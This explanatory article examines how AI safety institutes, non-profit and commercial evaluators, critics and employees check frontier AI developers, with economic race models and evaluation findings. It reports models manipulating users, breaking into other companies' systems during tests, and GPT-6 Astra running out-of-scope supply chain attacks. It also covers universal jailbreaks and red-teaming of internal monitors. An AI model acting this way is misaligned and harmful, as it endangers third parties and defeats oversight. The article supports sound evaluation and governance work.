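# Independent safety institutes and critics as a check on AI developers

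## Which institutions raise caution about AI, and what can they do?

A handful of frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They run their own safety tests and decide when a model is ready for the public. Various others monitor this process: state institutes, non-profits and consultancies that test models, campaign groups, academics, journalists and occasionally a developer's own staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that has pushed for laws on independent verification of AI companies, counts only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

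To act as a check on a developer, an outsider has to be able to find faults, make them known, or create consequences for ignoring them, such as fines, lost customers or bad press. Few outsiders can do all three. A tester who finds a fault but may tell only the developer depends on the developer's goodwill to act on it. A campaigner can reach millions of people but have no first-hand knowledge to share.

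A check can work without any formal power behind it. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, found that Google's Gemini model would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused the same request when a user made it directly. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. FAR.AI could not have ordered Google to do anything. (The account comes from Founders Pledge, a charitable funder that was backing FAR.AI's work with a $500,000 grant, so it is a friendly witness.)

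### Five kinds of body

The basic tool of these institutions is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its protections hold. Usually the tester gives the model a series of questions or scenarios and studies its responses. Some evaluations measure a model's skill at hacking or biology, and others test whether it lies or takes actions nobody asked for. An outside evaluator is an organisation, separate from the developer, that runs such tests or reviews the developer's safety practices.

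Some outside evaluators are AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, whatever their current names. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute was the first, and as of February 2026 it had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, was renamed CAISI in 2025 and CAISSI in 2026. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the*.

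Non-profit evaluators do much of the best-known work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and asks whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. SecureBio tests what models can do in biology. Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour, and Transluce develops ways to examine how AI systems behave.

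Commercial testers sell similar services. In February 2025 the US institute picked Scale AI, which mainly supplies training data to AI developers, as the first private evaluator to assess models on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported that under the arrangement a developer could have its model tested once and then choose whether to share the results with governments. The consulting firm Accenture entered the field in September 2026, when Anthropic engaged it as an embedded evaluator, one that works inside the company with access much like an employee's.

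Critics press developers in public and have no formal access. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, publishes an index that gives AI companies letter grades for safety. Other critics try to change public opinion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a gathering in Berkeley, California, where people who normally made videos about romance novels or tech tips got advice on how to tell their audiences that rogue AI could wipe out humankind.

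Employees also raise caution, and they know more and have more to lose than any other critic. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned in an open statement that the AI field was losing the ability to evaluate models that suspect they are being watched. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed that, as CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported.

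### Who can stop a release

The table sets out what each kind of body can do, with the developer itself in the last row for comparison.

| Body | Access to unreleased models | Freedom to publish | Legal force | Can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety institutes (UK, US) | Yes, by voluntary agreement | The government decides | None over developers | No |
| Non-profit evaluators | At the developer's invitation | Varies; some publish full reports | None | No |
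| Commercial testers | By contract | The contract decides | None | No |
| Critics | None | Full | None | No |
| Employees | Through their jobs | Confidentiality rules limit it | None | No |
| The developer | Full | Full | Owns the model | Yes |

So none of the five can stop a release. The European Union's AI Office, a regulator that also belongs to the international network of safety institutes, comes closest because it can demand corrective measures from developers and fine those that break the EU's AI law. Elsewhere, developers decide for themselves whether to release a system.

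In the United States, a federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. By contrast, CAISSI's testing of AI models depends on what companies volunteer, as the Associated Press points out, and the centre has no standard it could use to hold a model back.

A developer can set up its own internal checks. OpenAI has a safety panel led by Zico Kolter, a professor. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel may have one of the most*, suggested that he may hold unusual influence over the whole industry. GRC Outlook's *The Guardian Of AI*, a trade-press retelling, goes further and calls him the professor who can stop ChatGPT. Even if he can, he would be doing it as part of OpenAI. Developers can also change their internal commitments. Anthropic's first safety policy committed it to pausing development if it thought its models were unsafe,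 but Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported in February 2026 that the rewritten policy had dropped this commitment.

The access listed in the table's first column is also more limited than the word suggests. An outside evaluator normally reaches a model through the developer's API, the interface through which other software sends a model questions and receives its answers. The evaluator therefore has to give the test questions, in readable form, to the company being tested, which could then prepare for them. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own machines, but it would need the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and a developer's most valuable secret. Andrew Trask of OpenMined and his co-authors know of no developer that has ever handed over a frontier model's weights unencrypted so that an evaluator could protect its test questions, according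 to the summary of their technical report in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

### From training to release

Where an outsider can get in depends on how far along the model is.

A developer first trains a model on enormous amounts of data, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Outsiders have little part in this and mostly have to wait for something to test.

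A company's own staff start using a new model to write code and run experiments, often well before the public hears of it. For a long time, nobody outside the companies examined this internal deployment. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous at this stage, so tests timed to a public launch are not enough. A model with access to a company's computers can do damage there even if it is never sold. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR had by the spring of 2026 examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information on how those companies were using them, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

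Outsiders can also test the systems meant to monitor internal agents by red-teaming, which means trying to make a system fail or misbehave so that its owner can fix the fault. One METR employee spent three weeks red-teaming part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. In October 2026 METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which a METR employee carried out with a colleague from Redwood Research, another non-profit.

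In the next stage, pre-release testing, the developer runs its own evaluations and may invite others to run theirs. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

An evaluator at this stage still has to take a good deal on trust. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" to find out whether its measurements could be misleading for reasons it couldn't see from outside. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for that summer records that OpenAI's answers raised its confidence in the results. This is sensible practice, but it means that METR's assessment rested partly on the developer's own word.

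If the tests reveal a dangerous skill, the developer adds safeguards, such as further training to refuse certain requests, a filter that blocks them, or monitoring that catches misuse as it happens. Red-teamers then try to get past the safeguards. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes this as a cycle in which the developer tests, fixes and tests again before deciding whether to release the model. The developer can probably act on outside findings most easily during this cycle, because no customer depends on the model yet.

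The developer's leadership makes the decision. When it releases a model, the company usually publishes a system card, a document that reports the model's tests and risks. NPR found that system cards can give little detail about how the testers reached their results, which is one reason some evaluators publish full reports on their own websites.

An audit would go further than any of this by reviewing a developer's claims and practices against a standard, using evidence that the public cannot see. METR's reviews of Anthropic's published risk reports somewhat resemble an audit, since METR examines the company's own argument that its risks are under control. But AI evaluators do not yet have a uniform set of rules comparable to the accounting rules that financial auditors use.

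Once a model is on the market, anyone can test it, including critics the developer would never have invited, but by then users are already exposed to any faults they find.

### How the field grew

Outside inspection is much older than AI. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes a steam boiler explosion that killed one person at a German brewery in 1865. More than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the first TÜV, a type of inspection body that now certifies vehicles and medical devices. Business owners set up the association, not the state, and although they acted only after the explosion, this may be an encouraging precedent for a field that still relies on voluntary agreements.

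AI evaluation of this kind began small. In the summer of 2022, Beth Barnes left her research job at OpenAI because she thought a neutral third party should develop the tests. She told TIME that she had also been one of the company's most openly critical employees and expected to be more useful outside it. She started alone, under the name ARC Evals, within a non-profit called the Alignment Research Center. She first set out to learn whether a model could earn money, buy computing power and use it to spread copies of itself across the internet. Her team gave models every advantage it could think of, including tools and extra training, reasoning that a model that failed even then would be unlikely to succeed unaided. ARC Evals became independent as METR in December 2023 and had 20 employees by March 2024. Chris Painter, then its policy director, said at the time, "The evals are not ready."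 He is now its president, and in September 2026 he gave written testimony to the US Senate on incidents involving AI agents.

The British and American governments both set up AI safety institutes in November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had argued that AI companies could not "mark their own homework". That month the United Kingdom also held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 29 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that the developers of the most powerful systems are responsible for making them safe, including by testing them. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link safety institutes in a network, and leading developers pledged to support external red-teaming and evaluation of their models.

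Both the British and US institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. In February the British institute became the AI Security Institute, with a stated focus on risks such as biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. In June the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations" had held innovators back, and the institute's new instructions gave more weight to American competitiveness and threats from foreign AI, as Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reported. CAISI kept the task of making voluntary testing agreements with developers. It was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence", an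 order covered in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). CAISSI still evaluates advanced models and has a part in the administration's framework for testing them before deployment, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

Non-profit evaluators, once obscure, became somewhat fashionable. After a series of incidents in which AI systems behaved in ways their developers had not expected, Anthropic and OpenAI said in September 2026 that they would bring evaluators inside their companies. At the end of that month, executives of six technology companies signed a White House document that includes a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

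Donors had already increased their support for METR, which announced on 14 August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Its 2024 tax filing, reproduced in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, shows $13.6 million in contributions and $8.2 million in spending. The figures are not quite comparable, because commitments may take years to pay out and the filing counts contributions booked in a single year, but the increase is still large. In autumn 2024, a grant programme called the Audacious Project had provided about $17 million for METR's work, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In its *Progress Report* (2025) for November, METR told donors that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million in total. The commitments it raised were more than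 four times that total and about seven times what the US government allots to CAISSI in a year.

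## Why might developers test less than the public needs?

Frontier developers decide for themselves how long to test a model, and they may test less than the public needs for three reasons. Part of the harm from a faulty model falls on other people, rivals benefit when a developer spends longer on testing, and outsiders can't see how careful the developer was.

### Harm that falls on others

Suppose a developer has finished its planned tests and is deciding whether to test for another week. The extra week would cost $40 million and cut the chance of releasing a serious fault by 2 percentage points. The fault would cost the developer $500 million in repairs, compensation and lost business. It would cost other people $4.5 billion, perhaps because criminals used the model to break into hospitals and banks. (These figures are illustrative.)

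The week of testing is worth 2% of $500 million, or $10 million, to the developer. It would cost the developer $40 million, so the developer stops testing. To society as a whole, the week is worth 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million, which is well above its cost. Even a careful developer that calculates correctly can make this choice, because it pays the full cost of the testing and gets only a tenth of the benefit.

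Economists call harm of this kind an externality. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models it for companies that adopt AI systems, treating the damage a security breach does to outsiders as a multiple of the company's own loss (nine in the example above). When outsiders bear part of the loss, the company has reason to use capable AI more widely than is best for everyone.

The gap widens if the developer is also too optimistic. A developer that thought the extra week would remove only 1 percentage point of risk would value that week at $5 million. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model developers who expect less harm from their products than the rest of society does. They assume this optimism and don't show that AI companies have it.

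### Rivals benefit from delay

The $40 million doesn't include sales lost to competitors. If a rival also takes $20 million of the developer's sales during the delay, the week costs the developer $60 million. Society loses much less than that, because the customers still get a model from somebody.

Developers say they feel this pressure. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, it blamed a "collective action problem", meaning that the overall risk of catastrophe depends on what several developers do. It also argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". A company that only wanted to escape an inconvenient promise would say the same,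 so these statements are weak evidence on their own. But people involved in testing at OpenAI gave a similar account in 2025. They said they had only days to evaluate its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4, and sources attributed the rush to competition, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a simple mathematical model to study what such pressure could do. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster. A team that wins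 with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

A team gets 1 point if its own AI succeeds and 0 points if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others will do.

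When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(e × n), where n is the number of teams, up to a limit of 1. More teams and more enmity both push safety down. A higher µ pushes it up, because skill then counts for more in the race and cutting corners for less. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
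|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

If each team knows only its own capability and µ is high enough, adding teams lowers the risk, because the winner of a larger race is less likely to be a weak team that had to skimp on safety.

In this model, a disaster hurts developers as much as anyone else, yet they still skimp on precautions. So we can't assume that people who run AI companies will be careful enough just because they would also suffer in a catastrophe. But the model leaves out customers, courts and regulators, and it assumes that every precaution slows development. The percentages depend on those assumptions and don't measure how likely a real disaster is.

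*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people behave this way. Participants played a game in pairs, choosing between Safe and Unsafe development each round without knowing when the race would end. A Safe move took a player 1 step forward. An Unsafe move took the player 1.5 steps forward and earned more immediately, but it raised that player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied.

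Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe just after their opponent had done so. They also seemed more likely to choose it when they were behind, although this result was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another. The researchers found both patterns only after their preregistered hypotheses had failed, and a game with 338 participants is weak evidence about how a company board would behave. In a test of one of the failed hypotheses, participants whose risk of a setback could climb to 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those whose risk stopped at 60%. That is discouraging for anyone who expects the fear of an accident to keep a race safe.

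### Does publishing capability results feed the race?

From left to right in the table, the teams know more about each other, and the danger rises or stays about the same. (At low µ and low enmity, the order of the last two columns can reverse, but complete ignorance is never the more dangerous option.) Outside evaluators publish measurements of what models can do, partly so that the public can see danger coming, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model, publishing them could increase the danger.

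A team that knows its exact lead also knows how much safety it can keep without losing the race. When everyone's capability is public, the leader sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by e, the enmity between teams. At full enmity, a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability can't tell whether the race is close, so cutting safety would add risk for an uncertain gain.

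This result depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) include luck, so a higher score improves a competitor's chances but doesn't guarantee a win. When capabilities are public, competitors who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that making capabilities public is less risky than leaving each side to know only its own, unless small leads are very likely to decide the race. They had two states and a military technology in mind, so the result may not fully apply to half a dozen companies.

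The harm from publication depends on how much a small lead matters in AI. If companies keep overtaking each other and a few months' lead isn't decisive, publication probably does little harm. If a small lead let one company use its model to build the next one much faster, the older, more pessimistic result would matter more.

Companies advertise their own scores when they release a model, so an evaluator who publishes another score tells rivals little. The case for withholding scores is stronger for unreleased models, because an exact figure could reveal how close a competitor is. An evaluator could say publicly whether such a model had crossed a danger threshold and withhold the score until release.

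This does not justify secrecy about safeguards, because the two models vary what teams know about capability, and neither includes anyone who could penalize a team for carelessness.

### Outsiders cannot see how careful a developer was

A developer that spends an extra week testing its model and one that skips that week can both tell the public that they tested extensively. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, write that there is no independent way to tell companies with excellent safety practices from those with mediocre ones. If customers could see how well each developer had tested its model, they could reward the careful ones, and competition would improve safety.

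Critics point to July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. They argue that the public knows about this only because the companies chose to disclose it. That slightly overstates the case, because Hugging Face, the AI platform that OpenAI's models attacked, says its security team also noticed suspicious activity. The argument fits the Anthropic cases better, because nobody detected those when they happened.

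Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier AI Auditing* that when quality is hidden, less careful developers can make claims similar to those of responsible ones while spending less. Economists call this adverse selection, and over time it can drive careful developers out of the market or lead them to become less careful.

A developer also has a conflict of interest that can be hard to spot. It wants to launch quickly and win customers, but it also judges whether its model is too risky to launch. Brundage and colleagues say this puts pressure on a company's safety staff to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. An outside evaluator has no launch deadline to meet, although one that the developer pays or invites has other reasons to be agreeable. Some of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if audits became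 normal. Their argument doesn't depend on their being impartial, but they don't show how often safety staff give in to this pressure.

### What an outside check would have to add

An outsider can change the developer's calculation without any power to stop a release. Go back to the extra week of testing, before competition raised its price. Suppose that outsiders find and publicise a remaining fault with probability q, and that this costs the developer K in fines, lost contracts or bad press. A fault now costs the developer $500 million plus, on average, q × K. The week pays for itself if

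0.02 × ($500 million + qK) ≥ $40 million

so qK has to reach $1.5 billion.

If outsiders catch three faults in four (q = 0.75), K must be at least $2 billion. If they catch only one in ten (q = 0.1), K must be at least $15 billion, three times the total harm the fault would do. The strength of the check depends on q multiplied by K, so a check that is weak in either can fail. For example, testers who catch three faults in four but cost the developer only $100 million per fault caught raise the value of the week of testing from $10 million to $11.5 million, which is too little to keep the developer testing.

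If outsiders find the fault before it hurts anyone, the public benefits, but the developer also avoids its $500 million loss. With q at 0.75, K would then have to be $2.5 billion instead of $2 billion to make the developer do the extra week of testing itself. A developer might even leave the work to others if outside testing is very good but isn't backed by penalties.

Competition makes the target harder to reach. If the delay costs $60 million, including sales lost to a rival, qK has to reach $2.5 billion. A check that covered all rivals would reduce this problem, because each would face a similar delay. Brundage and colleagues want wide participation in audits partly because they fear that otherwise responsible developers would bear the costs and fall behind their rivals.

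*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a similar device in a model of an AI race. Teams that skip precautions risk being found out, in which case nobody adopts their product and they earn nothing. K is therefore the whole reward for taking part, a far harsher penalty than a week of bad publicity.

### The case that developers will test enough

The argument above assumes that a serious fault would cost the developer only $500 million. If it would cost $2 billion, the extra week pays for itself and nobody needs an outside check. Developers have several reasons to fear a loss of that size.

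One remedy is liability. If a court made the developer pay for a third of the harm to others, the developer's losses would rise by $1.5 billion, the same amount that was needed from qK. Insurers might then monitor developers, because insurers would be paying the claims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines this idea for frontier AI and notes that insurers' influence can extend only as far as the developer's liability.

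But Brundage and colleagues point out that some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether. Guerreiro and colleagues stressed in an earlier version of their paper that charging developers for harm works poorly when the law limits what they can owe, or when they don't believe the harm will happen.

Liability fails for the worst disasters, since there might be nobody left to sue. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) proposes that developers put up money before deploying a highly capable system, and lose it if they deploy without independent safety certification, even if nothing goes wrong. This may be sensible, but it still requires an outside evaluator, which liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

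Competition for customers can make products safer, an effect the race model leaves out. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market in which one provider supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. In this model, competition generally leads the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

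The company that builds the underlying model may still spend too little on safety, because it doesn't collect the full value of what it provides. Tsoy also considers only everyday errors, not catastrophic risks. Customers may well punish a developer whose chatbot embarrasses them, but they have less reason to punish one whose model helps somebody attack a stranger.

A developer also has to answer to its staff. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI researchers signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", and chief executive Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If a company loses its researchers' trust, they could be hard to replace, and they know things no outsider does. But one signatory, Leo Gao, wanted companies to "coordinate to slow down the race",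 which no single employer can do. By September, executives were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), which suggests they did not think their own incentives were sufficient.

Some people doubt that the extra week would achieve much. The example assumes that the week removes 2 percentage points of risk, but some faults may appear only when real people use a model. In an interview that Guerreiro and colleagues quote, Altman said that the only way to deal with AI's risks properly is to "ship product and learn". They agree that developers can learn things from a model's use that they can't learn from prior analysis, but they would start with a limited group of users and let a regulator decide on wider release. Developers sometimes choose a limited release themselves, as Anthropic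 did with its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. Guerreiro and colleagues recall that when they first presented their paper, people often found it implausible that a company would limit a release voluntarily.

Finally, developers know their own models best. Even Freedman and Hadfield, who want a law requiring outside verification, say that most expertise in frontier AI safety sits inside the companies, and Brundage and colleagues accept that many developers invest substantially in safety and security. A large in-house team can study a model throughout its training, while an outside evaluator may get two weeks of access through an API. If money for testing is limited, spending it in-house could well find more faults per dollar. This is a strong argument for developers doing most of the testing, but a weaker one for letting them decide when to stop, because the team's employer bears all the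 losses from a delay but only part of the harm from missed faults. Colleagues who work closely together can also persuade each other to dismiss their doubts, and outsiders might notice problems they no longer see.

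## What do outside testers find that developers miss?

An outside evaluator can check a developer's work by repeating or reviewing its tests, or by investigating the same risk with different methods. Repeating a test may reveal that the developer ran it badly or misreported the result. But it won't reveal a fault that the test can't detect, so a different method usually adds more.

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an October 2024 blog post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), argues that outsiders can verify companies' claims and build a fuller picture of a system than its developer might get alone. At the time, AISI thought the science of testing was too young for outside tests to certify a system as safe.

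### Shared blind spots

Suppose a model has 100 serious faults, and the developer's own testers miss 20 of them. Outsiders have less time and access, so they miss 50. If the two groups' errors are independent, the outsiders miss half of the 20 faults the insiders missed, and 10 faults get past both groups. If the outsiders have the same blind spots as the insiders, as many as 20 could get past both. In that case, the outsiders would still report 50 faults, but the developer would already know about all of them.

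A team that finds far fewer faults can be more useful than that. If it found only 15, but the insiders had missed all 15, just 5 would remain. The usefulness of outside testers depends on their chance of finding a fault that is still there when the developer stops, which is the q in the earlier example of the extra week of testing. Here that chance is 50% if the errors are independent, and it can fall to zero if they aren't.

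Testers who use the same AI model to check their results can also miss the same problems. In some of its safety tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied largely on the previous Claude model to grade the answers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, recommended using several language models for important reviews, ideally with people checking their judgements, so that one model missing something would matter less.

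### Security flaws and safeguards

In July 2025 CAISI, as the US institute was then called, worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent and found two new flaws. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems that the agent could reach during a session, and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI built an attack to prove this, and it worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

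CAISI's testers first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. (CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's engineers made this mistake, but OpenAI attributes it to CAISI.) OpenAI credits the later discovery to a team with expertise in both conventional cybersecurity and AI agents. People who knew only one of those fields might well have dismissed the flaws.

CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but its team found the flaws by attacking the version OpenAI had already released, so OpenAI's own testing had apparently missed them too. OpenAI might have found them later, but possibly not before criminals did.

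The British institute, AISI, worked with OpenAI for longer. From May to August 2025 it tested the safeguards meant to stop people using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. AISI tested prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI tested again, with the two teams meeting roughly once a week. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI repaired parts of the product, changed how it enforced its policies, and further trained its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous content. AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end. OpenAI doesn't say how long these repairs took.

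AISI had much better access than a real attacker would have. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, versions of the models with some protections removed, and inside information about how the company's monitoring worked. OpenAI also stopped its systems from banning AISI's accounts. This let AISI find problems faster, but OpenAI says some of them would have been much harder for a malicious user to discover. The number of reports is therefore a better measure of how useful AISI was to OpenAI's engineers than of how much danger the public was in.

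OpenAI had also put these biological safeguards through more than 5,000 hours of other testing, some of it by outsiders. AISI still found things to fix, which suggests its work didn't just repeat the other tests. But many of the reports concerned prototypes that OpenAI was still changing, and its own staff could have caught some of the same problems before launch.

Anthropic took part in similar work. According to NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, Anthropic also made security improvements because of CAISI's research and evaluations. All these accounts come from organisations that wanted the partnership to look successful, though OpenAI had little to gain from inventing serious flaws in its own product.

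In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of testing, AISI also reports that its experts found "universal jailbreaks" for every system they tested. These techniques override a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. But the time the experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart, from minutes to several hours.

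A 40-fold rise is encouraging because it means that a developer can make an attack take much longer. But it comes from comparing just two models, and AISI says the time has increased only for certain models and kinds of request. Several hours isn't long for a determined group with the right skills. The models came out in 2024 and 2025, so the comparison doesn't show how well the safeguards on 2026 models resist attacks. According to its list of publications, AISI was also red-teaming the monitors that frontier developers use internally by July 2026.

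### How good are the models at hacking?

AISI tests hacking skill partly on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model can attack without hurting anyone. One of these, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company network that takes 32 steps to attack completely. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. For its next hard test, Zero Energy, AISI built a network with stronger security and no planted way in.

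| Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and the Zero Energy counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

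The simulation was in several ways easier than a real break-in. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The network had automated protection but no security staff watching for intruders. A setup error also let the models start with more access than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation, Infosecurity Magazine reported in *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But the older model failed every time under the same conditions, so the improvement between models looks real.

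Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concluded from its own investigation that the model met the company's threshold for "critical" cyber capability. OpenAI says this was partly because the model had found several flaws in a hardened operating system and used them to gain full control. Irregular, a commercial tester, was less alarmed, concluding in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could pose meaningful risks to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

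So on this question, one of the outside testers found less than the developer did, and AISI's later results fit the developer's more worrying conclusion better. The disagreement may be partly about what "hardened" means, since the word can describe many levels of protection and the testers attacked different targets. AISI also misjudged the danger. It had spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

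Other people can learn something new from an outside test even when it only confirms what the developer knows. AISI runs the same tests on models from rival companies, which a developer normally can't do before its rivals release them. On AISI's hardest set of narrow hacking tasks, for example, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%. AISI also found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. This gives hospitals and banks a rough idea of how soon attackers could get the hacking abilities of today's closed models without asking a developer for access.

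### Attacks that nobody asked for

Before the public release of GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether the model would attack targets that its user had put off limits, which is a separate question from whether it can hack. AISI gave it security work in a simulation and watched for supply chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. Astra completed such an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

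In its safety overview, by contrast, OpenAI wrote that its own tests found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post from the software security company Socket, describes another simulation, which produced 34 serious warnings about Astra's behaviour across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol.

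Both results could be right. The 34 warnings amount to about one per 1,600 tasks, while AISI chose a situation where it had reason to expect trouble. A model can behave better than its predecessor on most work but much worse in one kind of situation. A developer that looked mainly at the average could miss this sort of fault, which a different method is supposed to find.

AISI's 29.2% isn't an estimate of how often Astra would do this for real customers. AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers, which OpenAI designed to block such attacks, and the model may have recognised that it was in a simulation. Astra also often asked for permission before attacking and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, so the reply may account for some of the attacks. But even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems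 were in scope, Astra occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets.

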